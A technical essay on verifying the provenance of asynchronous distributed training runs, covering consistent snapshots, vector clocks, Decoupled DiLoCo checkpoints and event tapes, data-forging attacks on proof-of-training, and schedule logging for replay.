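The recorded state may not match the system's actual state at any instant. Chandy and Lamport show this with two processes, p and q. At the start, p is in state A, q is in state C, and no messages are in transit. Process p records state A and sends a marker to q. Before the marker reaches q, p sends a message M and moves to state B, q sends a message M′ and moves to state D, and p receives M′ and returns to state A. The marker then arrives, and q records state D.

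The snapshot therefore has p in A, q in D and M′ on its way to p. In the actual run, p was in B the whole time M′ was in transit, so the recorded combination never occurred.

Chandy and Lamport nevertheless prove that the snapshot is a state the system could have passed through. They call an event "prerecording" if it happens before its process records its state, and "postrecording" otherwise. Suppose a postrecording event comes immediately before a prerecording one. The two events must be on different processes, because once a process has recorded its state, all its later events are postrecording. The second event also can't be the receipt of a message sent in the first, because the marker would have travelled ahead of that message and the receiver would have recorded its state before the message arrived.

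So neither event influenced the other, and swapping them doesn't change what follows. Repeated swaps put all the prerecording events before all the postrecording ones, and the state between the two groups is the snapshot. In the example, one swap is enough, after which q sends M′ before p sends M.

Auditors have good reason to treat a snapshot as a legitimate state. Using the same local computations they actually performed, the machines could have gone from the real state at the start of the recording to the snapshot, and from the snapshot to the real state at the end. If honest machines produced the final weights, those weights descend from the snapshot.

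Chandy and Lamport designed the algorithm to detect "stable" properties, which remain true once they become true, such as a computation having finished. Many violations of a training rule are also stable. For example, once the trainer has applied an update from a forbidden dataset, every later state has that update in its history. If the snapshot's history contains such an update, the run had one by the time the recording ended, and if it doesn't, the run had none when the recording began. This application to training is an inference from their theorem.

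A snapshot gives an asynchronous run a well-defined model state only if it covers every channel through which processes influence each other. Suppose learners A and B take documents from a shared queue that is left out of the snapshot. When A takes document 7, that affects which document B gets, but the recorded clocks treat A's and B's actions as concurrent. The saved files could then show document 7 as both used by A and still waiting in the queue. Treating the queue as another process, with its own state and markers, fixes this.

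Reordering also preserves the syncer's decisions but not their timing. An auditor can use a snapshot and the vector clocks to establish that A's fragment was included in a merge, but not that it arrived within an eight-second grace window. Likewise, a claim about the model's state at noon on the tenth day is precise only to within the time it took to record the snapshot.

The argument does not justify reordering updates on a single server, where momentum can make the order matter. Those updates all occur on the same machine, so the happened-before relation fixes their order.

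### How Decoupled DiLoCo saves a checkpoint

Decoupled DiLoCo uses both vector clocks and the snapshot algorithm. Each worker, whether a learner or the syncer, keeps a vector clock that records its own step and the latest step it has received for every other worker. It attaches this clock to each message. The channels deliver messages in order, as the snapshot algorithm requires. The clocks also help the system discard old data safely and log a run for later replay.

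The syncer starts a checkpoint when its step count reaches a multiple of a chosen interval. It records the global weights and the outer optimiser's values, and continues training. Its messages already carry its clock, so it needs no separate markers. When a learner receives a clock in which the syncer's step is a multiple of the interval, it saves its weights and inner optimiser values. Its next message to the syncer carries the updated clock, so the syncer can detect that this learner has saved.

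Some learner messages may still be in transit when the syncer starts the checkpoint. The syncer saves them as they arrive and, after a restart, processes them again as if the learners had just sent them. Without this, the system could deadlock, presumably because the syncer would wait for reports that the learners had already sent. The number of saved messages can differ between learners.

A crashed learner will never return a marker, so the syncer leaves it out of the checkpoint. When the learner restarts, it copies its state from a healthy learner instead of loading a saved one. It first waits for a merged fragment from the syncer, notes the attached clock, and asks the healthy learner for a copy of its weights and optimiser values. The healthy learner sends the copy only after it has received the same clock from the syncer. The recovering learner stores any fragments that arrive in the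 meantime and applies them once it has the copy. The procedure may take at most 24 syncer steps, which limits how stale the recovered state can be.

The Decoupled DiLoCo paper presents this checkpoint as a way to recover from failures, and leaving out a failed learner is fine for that purpose. An auditor also has to check whether the run restarted from the checkpoint. If it did, the missing learner's unmerged work was lost and has no effect on the final weights. But if the run continued, and a learner that the syncer had left out later resumed from its old local state, that state would influence the final weights without appearing in the checkpoint. The paper also lists only weights and optimiser values for each learner in the checkpoint, but recomputing the next step requires each learner's position in the data and random seeds too.

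### A server that applies updates one at a time

A parameter server of this kind has the clearest intermediate states, since its memory contains exactly one numbered version at any moment. But an auditor who restarts from that version alone will lose any gradients in transit and get a different next version. The training rule updates the server's current weights, although the gradient may have been computed from older ones.

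Even when a run has a well-defined model state, its updates need to be numbered with some care. In *Improved Asynchronous Parallel Optimization Analysis for Stochastic Incremental Methods*, Leblond, Pedregosa and Lacoste-Julien (2018) compare several definitions of the update index t. The usual one, which they call "after write", counts completed updates, so version t is what the memory actually contains after t updates. This is the natural numbering for an auditor who wants to identify states.

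Ordering updates by when they finish, however, distorts the record of which data was used. In the paper's example, two processors each pick one of two training examples with equal probability. One example affects a single weight and is quick to process, while the other affects a million weights and is slow. If either processor picks the quick example, that update finishes first, so the first completed update uses the quick example three times out of four instead of half the time. If the first update used the slow example, both processors must have picked it, so the second update used it too.

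An auditor who tests whether the trainer drew the data at random could wrongly accuse an honest trainer if the test uses the order of the updates. Testing the data in the order the machines drew it is safer. For language models, the bias in the update order should be small if all batches contain about the same number of tokens, but large differences in machine speed would still affect the order.

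### Fragments merged at different steps

Decoupled DiLoCo's syncer merges one of the model's 24 fragments at each step, so its copy always combines fragments last merged at different steps. At step 1,000, it has just merged one fragment, while the fragment due next has not changed since step 977. The copy is still a well-defined model state because a single process holds all of it. The syncer also merges the fragments in a fixed cycle, so an auditor can work out from the step number alone when it last merged each one.

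In normal operation, no learner trains on the syncer's patchwork copy of the model. A learner updates all of its fragments at every step but replaces them one at a time. At step 1,000, for example, it may have trained one fragment for 20 steps since that fragment was last replaced, and another for only two. The learner computes its gradients on its own mixture of fragments, so a gradient that an auditor computed on the syncer's copy would not have been used in the run.

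The training rule acts on a single fragment. The outer optimiser produces a new global version of the fragment from the previous global version, from 24 steps earlier, and the versions that the learners sent. An auditor who has these inputs, the outer momentum, and the learners' step and token counts can therefore check each merge separately. The learners' own steps need a separate check, starting from the learners' saved states.

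A merge may take two learner steps, during which the learner continues to train its old copy of the fragment. Under the overwriting rule, the new version then replaces that copy, erasing the effect of those two steps on that fragment but not on the others. An auditor who wants to account for all the data therefore can't ignore these steps. The paper doesn't discuss this, but it follows from the published algorithm.

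The delivered file contains one definite set of weights, whichever copy it comes from. The trainer still has to declare the source, because the syncer's copy after the last step, one learner's copy and an average of all the learners' copies would be three different models.

### Writing without locks

Intermediate model states are least well defined in Hogwild!-type training, in which processors share memory without locks. Suppose the memory holds two weights, (1.0, 1.0). One processor reads the first weight as 1.0. A second processor then lowers the first weight to 0.9, and a third lowers the second weight to 0.8. The first processor now reads the second weight as 0.8 and computes its gradient at (1.0, 0.8), although the memory held only (1.0, 1.0), (0.9, 1.0) and (0.9, 0.8).

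Mania, Pan and colleagues (2015), in *Perturbed Iterate Analysis for Asynchronous Stochastic Optimization*, found a way to describe such a run as a sequence anyway. They number the updates in the order in which the processors drew their data, and define

x_{i+1} = x_i − γ g(x̂_i, s_i),

where γ is the learning rate, s_i is the data for update i, and x̂_i is the mixture that the processor actually read. The vector x_i is the starting point plus all the updates numbered below i. They treat x̂_i as x_i with some noise added, which lets them apply much of the standard theory of gradient descent.

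The x_i are known as perturbed iterates. Mania and colleagues call all but the first and last of them "fake", because the memory may never have contained them. The first is the real starting state. The last is exactly what the memory holds when every processor has finished, because each update is an addition and the order of additions doesn't affect the sum.

The final weights can therefore have a well-defined history even though the intermediate states do not exist. Given every x̂_i and every batch, an auditor could recompute each gradient, add them all up and compare the result with the file, but this would take enormous resources. Leblond and colleagues show that x̂_i differs from x_i by the overlapping updates that the process reading the weights missed, and that it can miss an update for some weights but not others. Recording what it missed therefore takes one bit per weight for each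 overlapping update. For a model with 13 billion weights and ten overlapping updates, that is 130 billion bits, or about 16 gigabytes, for every update in the run. Saving x̂_i itself would take 26 gigabytes, as much as the whole model.

The equation also relies on conditions that large training runs often violate. The updates must be additive, which rules out a shared momentum buffer or Adam's running averages, since these make the order of updates matter. Computer arithmetic rounds after each addition, so even plain sums can differ in the last digits. Each write to a weight must also be atomic, meaning no other write can interrupt it. Otherwise two processors may both read 1.0, subtract their own changes and write back the results, and one change is lost. When Leblond and colleagues ran their tests without atomic writes, the algorithms could not reach high accuracy.

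Both papers prove that such runs converge, but mostly for convex functions with a single minimum, so an auditor can't use these results to argue that the schedule hardly matters for a neural network.

A trainer who wants auditable states can pause the run periodically. If every processor finishes its current update and then stops, the memory holds a complete, well-defined model state, as it does at the end of the run. Pausing loses some efficiency, but doing it once an hour would slow training only slightly.

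### Gossip training without a reference copy

Gossip training has no server. Each machine trains its own copy of the model and occasionally averages it with a neighbour's. The snapshot algorithm still works because it does not require a central process, provided that the channels deliver messages in order and the group of machines is connected. The result is a definite state of the whole run, but it contains one model per machine.

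The model state of an asynchronous run depends on the messages in transit as well as the saved weights. Suppose machine A has a weight of 1.0 and machine B has 0.6. They send each other their values, and each replaces its own value with the average, so both should end at 0.8. A snapshot may be taken after A has averaged but before B has received A's message. It then contains 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B, and the value 1.0 on its way to B. This is a consistent cut, but an auditor who averaged only the saved weights would get 0.7, although the average was 0.8 before the exchange and is 0.8 again after it.

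A trainer could define "the model" as the average of all copies once every pending message has arrived. That average is well defined, but as with the syncer's patchwork, probably no machine ever computed a gradient from it. A claim about an intermediate state of a gossip run is therefore best stated as a claim about all the copies and messages together, and the trainer would need to add a rule for deriving the delivered file from them. Chandy and Lamport did not discuss training, so these conclusions extend their work. Their algorithm also assumes a fixed set of processes, so a run that machines join and leave would need further rules.

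### Machines that misreport their state

All of this assumes that the machines follow the rules. If a learner has loaded the syncer's fragment from step 1,000 but falsely reports that it has received nothing since step 999, the faulty checkpoint described above would pass the vector-clock test.

A Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way, including lying. *Building a Verifiable Logical Clock for P2P Networks* (2024) gives an example with three processes, one of them dishonest. One message depends on another, but the dishonest process leaves out the dependency. The earlier message carries the clock (1, 0, 0) and the later one carries (0, 2, 3), so they look concurrent, and an honest receiver may process them in the wrong order.

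Digital signatures help with part of this. If each process signs its own counter, a dishonest process can change only its own position in the clock. A learner can't claim to have received a merge that the syncer hasn't made, but it can still hide a merge it has received by attaching an older counter that the syncer signed. Signed receipts would make hiding harder if the syncer refused to continue with a learner that had not acknowledged the latest fragment.

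A machine may also give different parties different information. *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases* (2020) describes vector clocks as unsuitable when participants may be dishonest. In its example, a faulty machine sends two other machines different messages with the same vector clock, (0, 1, 0). When those two machines compare clocks, the clocks match, which wrongly indicates that both have received the same messages. In a training run, a dishonest syncer could send one version of a fragment to half of the learners and another to the rest, or a trainer could show one snapshot to a regulator and another to a customer.

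Signed commitments make this kind of lie provable. Each machine includes in its message a hash of the content and a hash of its previous message, then signs the whole message. If it signs two different messages with the same number, anyone who holds both can prove the fraud without trusting either recipient. But recipients have to compare what they received to find the conflict, and the simplest way is for every machine to publish its hashes in one log that all parties can read. For a snapshot, each machine would sign the hash of its saved state together with its vector clock, and the auditor would check the signatures, the clocks and the messages in transit against the log.

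Signatures guard against forgery only if different parties hold the keys. In a shared run, one partner can't easily forge another's history, but a trainer who owns all the machines also owns all the keys, and can invent learners, clocks and messages that form a consistent snapshot of training that never took place. Publishing the hashes during the run forces such a trainer to invent these records as the claimed run proceeds, not afterward. A hardware witness could keep the keys from the trainer.

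## What a provenance claim asserts

A consistent snapshot gives an auditor a definite state to examine, but the trainer still has to say how training reached it. A trainer might claim any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

- This file is the one the trainer signed.
- These records accompany the file.
- An admissible history, meaning one that obeys the declared training rules, leads to these weights.
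- This history is the one that happened.
- No undeclared data or updates entered the weights.

All five claims are called provenance, so a customer told that a model has "verified provenance" needs to ask which one the auditor checked.

### Signatures and records

To sign a model, the trainer hashes the weights file and uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to Balan and colleagues, a signature shows that data came from an authentic source and that nobody altered it on the way. A customer who downloads the file from a mirror site can therefore confirm that it is the trainer's release. But a trainer can sign anything, including a competitor's model, so a signature doesn't prove that the signer trained the model. Asynchronous training makes no difference, because the signature covers only the finished file.

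Records add an account of how the file was produced. The training ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* provides only such an account, since its checks do not verify the computation. The paper overstates what the Merkle root does when it describes the root as binding the trainer to the exact dataset used. The root only fixes a list of document identifiers, and training may never have used those documents. Unless each identifier is a hash of the document's text, a trainer could also rewrite a document and keep its identifier.

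### Histories that obey the rules

Let S_t be the training state after t updates, B_t the next batch, and F the declared rule for one update. In a synchronous run, the next state is a function of the last state and the batch:

S_{t+1} = F(S_t, B_t).

A history of n updates is admissible for a given file if it meets four conditions:

1. S_0 is a starting state that the rules allow, such as the output of a declared random generator with a declared seed.
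2. The rules allow the batches B_0, ..., B_{n−1} in that order.
3. For every t, the distance between S_{t+1} and F(S_t, B_t) is at most ε, the auditor's tolerance.
4. The weights in S_n are exactly those in the file.

The third condition follows *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which studies whether a trainer can prove that a model has "forgotten" some of its data. The paper calls a sequence of weights and batches a valid log if each recorded step lies within ε of the recomputed one. This definition fixes the starting weights but allows the data in any order, so the condition on order is an addition.

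If any of these conditions were loose, false provenance claims could pass. Shavit points out that without a rule about the start, a trainer could claim that the finished weights were the random initial values and that no training had happened. A trainer could also submit invented checkpoints if the third condition were missing.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) aim to prove that a legitimate path of gradient steps leads from a public starting model to the released weights under declared settings. To be useful, such a claim must assert that the trainer knows a path, not just that one exists. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with 256-bit hashes. Some pair of 257-bit inputs must share a hash, because there are more inputs than hashes, but that doesn't mean anyone can name the pair. Similarly, a legitimate path might lead to a stolen model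 without the thief being able to produce it.

### Without a schedule, a set of possible states

Thudi and colleagues define their logs only for updates that follow one another in sequence. Extending the definition to asynchronous training, which they did not do, requires one more input. Let r(t) be the number of the version from which a machine computed update t. Then

S_{t+1} = F(S_t, W_{r(t)}, B_t), with t − s ≤ r(t) ≤ t,

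where s is now the largest staleness that the rules allow. If the trainer kept no record of r(t), the last state and the batch no longer determine the next state. It could be any member of a set with up to s + 1 members, one for each permitted read version. Over n updates there are at most (s + 1)^n assignments of versions. The true number is a little lower, because the first few updates have fewer versions to read.

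The one-weight model from the discussion of staleness shows how the set grows. Its weight starts at 1.0, the gradient equals the weight, and the learning rate is 0.1. With three updates and a staleness of at most 1, the formula allows 2³ = 8 assignments. The first update can only read version 0, so four remain:

| Version read for the second update | Version read for the third update | Final weight |
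|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.729 |

With a tight tolerance, an auditor can reject the claim if the weight received is 0.73. If it is 0.72, the auditor can accept that an admissible history exists but can't tell which of two schedules produced the weight.

For 100,000 updates and a staleness of up to 3, the bound is 4^100,000, a number with more than 60,000 digits. The auditor's work depends on how many intermediate versions the trainer saved. If the trainer saved every version, the auditor can test each update separately in at most four attempts, or 400,000 in total. But saving every version of a model with 13 billion weights would take 2.6 petabytes. If the trainer saved only every thousandth version, the auditor might have to test as many as 4^1,000 combinations between consecutive checkpoints.

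The count assumes that every update has a single read version and that the auditor knows the order of the updates and which batch went into each. Other designs leave more unknown. In Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners and a quorum of one, any non-empty group of learners could have taken part in a given merge. That makes 255 possibilities per merge, not counting differences in which versions the learners held.

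### How a committed schedule restores the function

A schedule lists r(t) for every update, along with the order of updates and the batch used for each. The auditor can use it to recompute the states in order. The first update must have used W_0, and it produces W_1. The second used W_0 or W_1, and the schedule specifies which. Every later update also uses a version the auditor has already computed, so the starting state, the batches and the schedule determine every state, apart from rounding. With four permitted versions per update, the read versions for 100,000 updates fit into 25 kilobytes.

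The trainer also has to commit to the schedule. If the trainer can pick a schedule after seeing the final weights, the claim is only that at least one of a vast number of schedules produces those weights. A commitment limits the claim to one schedule, and the auditor can usually detect a false schedule by recomputing the updates. If a machine used W_103 but the schedule lists W_100, the auditor computes the gradient at W_100 and gets a different update, unless the two versions are so similar that the difference is within the tolerance.

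Shavit suggests that trainers commit to their settings and data batches before training starts, when they don't yet know which weights will result. In most asynchronous runs, trainers can't commit to the schedule this early, because it depends on how fast the machines run. They may not be able to commit to the data order either, if a server hands out documents to whichever machine is free. They can commit in advance to the documents and the rule for assigning them, but have to commit to the actual assignments as the run proceeds. Shavit sees a similar difficulty with reinforcement learning, where the model's own behaviour generates the training data.

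### Why weights do not fix their history

Even with a committed schedule, an admissible history might not be the actual one. Thudi and colleagues make the case for this in the setting of data deletion. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An update depends on the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have the same or nearly the same average.
2. An auditor who allows for rounding has to accept any batch whose update falls within the tolerance of the recorded one.
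3. If a suitable substitute exists for every batch that contained a certain document, then a second history exists with the same weights at every step and without that document.
4. Both histories are admissible, so neither the final weights nor the whole sequence of checkpoints can show which one took place.

The first premise has a mathematical basis. Suppose the examples in two batches are drawn independently from the same source. Let b be the batch size and σ² the variance of the updates that single examples would produce. Each batch's update then lies within ε of the average update with probability at least 1 − σ²/(bε²). If σ²/(bε²) is 0.01, both updates are within ε of the average at least 98% of the time, and therefore within 2ε of each other. Larger batches make agreement more likely because the differences between examples average out.

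The third premise is harder to defend. Thudi and colleagues prove that substitutes exist for any tolerance above zero, but the proof assumes a trainer who can choose any batch size and draw on unlimited fresh data. They acknowledge that they have not shown what these substitutes look like. They also searched for substitutes on a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, they found some that missed the recorded weights by about 10⁻⁶.

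With duplicate documents, the argument requires no search. Thudi and colleagues ask what should happen when two people contribute identical data and only one withdraws it. Similarly, suppose two websites carry the same article and the trainer has a licence from only one of them. Training on either copy gives the same weights, so re-execution can't reveal which copy the trainer used, even with a tolerance of zero. Only a record of where each document came from can show this, and the auditor would have to check that record by other means.

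### How hard the coincidences are to produce

The best reply concerns batches with different content. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that a false batch is a threat only if its error looks like the error of an honest recomputation. Most earlier papers on these attacks did not measure honest error, so they had no baseline for calling the attacks' errors "small".

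Researchers trained four models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters, on tables, images and text. They recomputed each recorded step ten times and measured how much the results differed. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest error without an attack was about 10⁻⁶. They then ran the published attacks on the same kind of records. When an attack had to replace a whole batch, its error was at least 10,000 times the error without an attack in 32-bit arithmetic, and about 100 times in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few digits of precision. An auditor with a well-chosen tolerance would have caught all of these attacks.

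However, when the attack had to replace only one example in a batch of 100, its error in bfloat16 was sometimes no larger than the honest error. This matters because developers commonly train large language models in bfloat16, and a trainer may want to hide only one document.

An auditor who sets a tight tolerance can also reject honest trainers. On a small digit classifier, the honest error was around 10⁻⁸ when the auditor used the same type of chip as the trainer, but when the chips differed, it reached 10⁻⁶ in one setting. Thudi and colleagues reported an error of about that size for their substitutes on a similar model, so an auditor who has to allow for different chips may be unable to rule out such substitutes. Suliman and colleagues also discuss Baluta and colleagues' stricter position that the auditor should accept no error, since the same seeds, software and hardware ought to give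 identical results. Suliman and colleagues confirm that this is achievable on the original type of chip but consider it unrealistic as a general demand.

Different training batches can sometimes produce exactly the same gradient. For a fully connected network, Suliman and colleagues prove that this can't happen when each batch is a single example. For larger batches, they prove that infinitely many can share a gradient if the batch size and the number of input values are both large enough compared with the network's first layer. The inputs in these batches can be any real numbers, but a pixel in a valid image has one of 256 values. The researchers knew of no efficient way to find a matching batch of valid images, and they conjecture that it may be infeasible.

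The reply therefore holds for the attacks known in 2024, on small models, with an auditor who knows the honest error. A trainer with far more computing power might still find a better attack. Neither team studied asynchronous runs. Unless the schedule is committed, a dishonest trainer can compute a false batch from any of s + 1 versions of the weights, which gives more chances of a match at every update.

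### The history that happened

In Shavit's framework, the auditor wants the original training transcript, or one very close to it, not just an admissible history. A different transcript doesn't count, even if it leads to the same weights. AI chips record a hash of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the trainer must later explain each recorded value with a transcript, T = {M, D, W}. M contains the settings, the loss function and the random seed, D is the ordered sequence of batches, and W is a collection of intermediate checkpoints.

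Under the Proof-of-Training-Transcript definition, a transcript is a spoof if its data or settings differ from the originals by more than a set amount. The difference in data is the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one sequence into the other. A protocol must accept true transcripts with high probability. It is "F-hard" if no method that takes less than F time can produce a spoof that passes with a probability above 1 − δ₂. If δ₂ is 0.1, a protocol can be F-hard even when a spoof made in less than F time passes 85% of the time, so an auditor who wants to catch most spoofs needs a δ₂ close to 1.

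The definition therefore leaves lying possible but expensive. A dishonest trainer already has the true transcript and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to hide it. This makes the problem harder than the one proof-of-learning addresses, which is mainly to stop outsiders from claiming a model they did not train. Shavit thinks it plausible that a second legitimate transcript would be very difficult to find, since even one chip's share of the weights has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values. He leaves a provably secure protocol to future work.

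For an asynchronous run, the transcript would need the schedule as a fourth part, and the definition would need to limit how far the reported schedule may differ from the true one. Shavit does not consider this. If a rule concerns only which data the trainer used, a few wrong read versions may be harmless in themselves, but they would still make re-execution fail.

### What never entered the weights

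A transcript can be close to the original and still be incomplete. If the auditor treats a transcript as a spoof only when it differs from the original by at least 1,000 documents, one that omits 500 forbidden documents is close enough. The omission hardly affects a claim about total computing power, but it defeats a claim that no forbidden data was used. To support the second claim, the trainer has to account for every update and every document.

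Even a complete list of documents may omit something that shaped the model, namely the order in which it saw them. According to Thudi and colleagues, Shumailov and colleagues found that data order alone can slow training, stop it, or teach a model behaviour that is not present in the dataset. A trainer could therefore influence a model without adding any undeclared documents. In a synchronous run, the auditor can check the order against a declared seed. In an asynchronous run, network delays also affect the order, so an order the trainer chose deliberately could be mistaken for the result of those delays. A committed schedule shows the order but not the reason for it. This concern about asynchronous runs is an inference from the work on data order, which did not deal with asynchronous training.

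A provenance claim about one model doesn't show that its developer trained no others. Shavit notes that publishing hashed transcripts of large training runs would not prove that companies hadn't trained undisclosed models. Ruling out undisclosed models requires evidence about the machines, because the disclosed weights contain no trace of a separate run.

### Work that never reached the model

Some computation leaves no trace in the weights, even within a declared run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a system in which a learner that is too slow for one merge might still contribute to a later one. If a trainer's rules discarded that work instead, the learner would have processed documents and used chips, but none of the resulting changes would reach the global model.

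Under the definition of an admissible history, the discarded updates aren't part of the weights' history, because no later state takes them as an input. This seems right for a data claim, because if the discarded batches contained a forbidden book, the final weights were not trained on it.

Replaying only the updates that shaped the weights gives the wrong answer for a compute claim, because it leaves out discarded work. Suppose an agreement limits a run to 10²⁵ operations, and the trainer uses 1.04 × 10²⁵, with 8% going into discarded work. An auditor using this method will count only about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and conclude that the trainer kept to the limit. If the limit applies to all computation used, the trainer exceeded it.

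The two claims therefore need different records. For the data claim, the trainer must record which learners' work entered each merge and which batches that work came from. For the compute claim, the trainer must record everything the chips did, including failed steps and abandoned learners. Random snapshots of chip memory, as in Shavit's framework, would suit the compute claim, because the trainer has to explain whatever a sampled chip held, whether or not it ended up in a model. A compute limit also applies during training, so an auditor may want to check compliance then as well as at the end.

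Decoupled DiLoCo complicates the data claim because it merges the model one fragment at a time. A learner may miss the merge for one fragment and be in time for the next, so the documents it trained on still shape part of the model. The trainer can call those documents discarded only if the learner's work missed every merge.

The reason for discarding the work also matters. If a learner drops out because its network link was slow, its data has no direct effect on the weights. But if the trainer tests each learner on a secret set of exam questions and discards the learners that score badly, the questions influence the model even though they never appear in a batch. To rule this out, the trainer would have to declare the rule for excluding learners and record enough about arrival times for an auditor to check it.

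## Recording the schedule so that a run can be replayed

Nobody can predict which learners will finish in time for a given merge, since that depends on network delays, chip speeds and failures. But after the merge, the syncer can record which learners took part. If the trainer logs every outcome that depended on timing, an auditor can rerun the training and take those outcomes from the log.

Programmers use the same idea to debug parallel programs, which may give different results each time they run. For programs that exchange messages, *Distributed Order Recording Techniques for Efficient Record-and-Replay of Multi-threaded Programs* (2026) describes the approach as recording the order in which messages arrive and delivering them in that order in later runs. Shared memory is harder because traditional tools record the order of access by making the threads take turns, which slows the program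 down. Logging a Hogwild!-type training run this way would probably lose much of the speed gained by avoiding locks.

Systems that recover from crashes also rely on such records. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* uses the term "determinant" for the record of one unpredictable event. A recovering machine starts from a checkpoint and repeats its computation using the determinants.

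### What the log must hold

A complete schedule log answers every question that an auditor would otherwise have to settle by guessing:

| Item in the log | What is ambiguous without it |
|---|---|
| Machine | Which local weights and optimiser values the update came from |
| Read version | Which weights to compute the gradient at |
| Batch identifier | Which documents produced the gradient |
| Random seed | Which units the model switched off during the step |
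| Order of application | How much momentum each update inherited from earlier ones |
| Quorum membership | Which learners' fragments entered a merge |
| Merge weights | How much each learner's fragment counted |
| Arrival step | Which of a learner's steps used the old fragment and which the new one |

In DiLoCo-type training, the log needs to record the quorum, merge weights and arrival steps because all three affect the result. A parameter server has none of these, so its log can be shorter. For example, to see the effect of the arrival step, suppose a learner holds a single weight of 1.0, its gradient equals the weight, and the learning rate is 0.1. The learner takes two steps, and a merged fragment with the value 0.50 arrives after one of them. If the fragment arrives after the first step, the learner goes from 1.0 to 0.90, loads 0.50 and trains it down to 0.45. If it arrives after the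 second step, the learner goes from 1.0 to 0.81 and then loads 0.50, so its weight is 0.50 instead of 0.45.

Merge weights matter in a similar way. Learner A has moved a model parameter from 1.0 to 0.90, and learner B has moved it from 1.0 to 0.80. With equal merge weights, the average decrease is 0.15. If A's merge weight is four times B's because A processed twice as many tokens in the same number of steps, the average decrease is 0.12. The log can hold the token and step counts instead of the merge weights, because the declared rule computes the merge weights from those counts.

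The log also needs to record every failure and recovery, including which healthy learner the recovering one copied and at which step. Without this, an auditor can't tell what state the recovering learner resumed from.

Crashes can also destroy the log's latest entries. A "pessimistic" recovery protocol saves each event's determinant before the event can affect anything else, while an "optimistic" one saves it a little later and risks losing the last few. If one membership list is lost in a run with eight learners, an auditor has 255 possible groups to try, and the loss is likely to come when the schedule was unusually irregular.

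### Decoupled DiLoCo's event tape

Because timing decides who takes part in a merge and when a learner loads a fragment, the syncer in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* records an "event tape" during training. The tape contains the following for each worker at each local step:

- the worker's vector clock, which shows the messages it had received by then
- the token counters of each learner
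- any failure or recovery

In a replay, the syncer follows the recorded schedule instead of the quorum rule. Suppose the syncer merged fragments from learners 1, 2 and 5 at step 1,000 of the original run because learner 3 was late. In the replay, learner 3 may report first, but the syncer still waits for learners 1, 2 and 5 and leaves learner 3 out. It also uses the recorded token weightings. Each learner loads every fragment at the recorded local step, and fails and recovers at the same steps as in the original run.

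A replay is more fragile than the original run because the tape specifies which learners take part in each merge. If a learner fails during the replay, the others can't continue without it. According to the paper, the main remedy is to restart from a checkpoint.

The paper states that the mechanism guarantees bitwise-identical training, whatever the hardware conditions during the replay. The team built the replay mode and trained models with it. In the experiments with simulated failures, the workers followed synthetic tapes that a simulator had generated. But the paper doesn't report recording a real run, replaying it and comparing the two sets of weights, so the team has yet to demonstrate in print that the design can replay a real run exactly. The tape also removes only the variation that comes from timing. If a chip rounds a sum differently the second time, the weights will differ even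 though every worker followed the tape.

An outside auditor would also need batch identifiers, random seeds and hashes of the weights, none of which are among the tape's listed contents. Developers who replay their own run can presumably set up the same data pipeline again, but an auditor needs evidence of what that pipeline supplied.

A synchronous project offers a compact way to record the data. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone could replay any step. A seed and a list of source files determine a single sequence of 4,097-token text windows, however many machines take part. Every training step uses a fixed range of windows, so the step number alone identifies the batch. Random draws likewise depend only on the seed and a position.

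In Decoupled DiLoCo, each learner has its own share of the data, so each could have its own sequence of this kind. The log would then need only each learner's position in its sequence at each step. This extension to asynchronous training goes beyond what Donaghy and colleagues did. It doesn't work if a server hands out documents to whichever machine is free, because the log then has to list every assignment.

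### Recording the values as well

A log can also contain the numbers that machines send to one another. *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026), on debugging distributed training, uses both kinds of record. A developer can replay the structure and timing of a run from the order, size and duration of each communication. If the optional tensors (the arrays of numbers exchanged) were also recorded, the developer can inspect their values on a single machine.

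Zhong, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *SWIFT*, recorded tensors to speed up recovery from crashes. Their system is for synchronous training, and its logging method applies to models split into pipeline stages. Normally, when one machine fails, all of them go back to the last checkpoint. With SWIFT's log, only the replacement for the failed machine does:

1. Whenever a machine sends intermediate results or gradients to another machine, the sender keeps a copy. It notes the sender, the receiver and a timestamp, which identifies the training iteration and the part of the batch.
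2. The sender moves the copy to ordinary memory and then to disk, using time when its chips would otherwise be idle.
3. If a machine crashes, its neighbours upload their logs. The replacement loads the last checkpoint and processes the logged tensors in the order of their timestamps.

This cut recovery time by 36% for an image model and 58.5% for a language model, compared with restarting every machine from the checkpoint.

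The method requires deterministic computation, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Zhong and colleagues set the training software to use only deterministic algorithms, but that wasn't enough. At the start of a run, the software times several algorithms for certain operations and keeps the fastest. Two deterministic algorithms can give slightly different results, so a replacement machine that picked a different one would diverge from the original computation. SWIFT therefore saves the choice of algorithm, and an auditor's log would have to include such choices too.

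Zhong and colleagues found that an image model whose training crashed and was recovered from the log ended up as accurate as one trained without a crash. This is good evidence that the recovery did no harm, but an auditor would want to see that the weights matched.

SWIFT also deletes old logs after each checkpoint because they are no longer needed for recovery, though an auditor might need them. For a language model with 1.1 billion parameters on 16 machines, the log grew by about 8 gigabytes per iteration. Keeping the whole log for the 500,000 iterations that Zhong and colleagues assume for a full run would take about 4 petabytes.

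A replay that relies on recorded values may check too little to serve as an audit. *ZOCheck* (2026) keeps a second copy of a model up to date on a CPU by replaying logged updates. It is designed for fine-tuning that estimates each update by nudging the weights at random and running the model forward twice. The replay repeats the arithmetic on the weights in its original order but skips both forward passes, so it never uses the training data. This is ideal for recovery, but an auditor who did the same would confirm only that the logged updates lead to the final weights, not that the updates came from the declared data.

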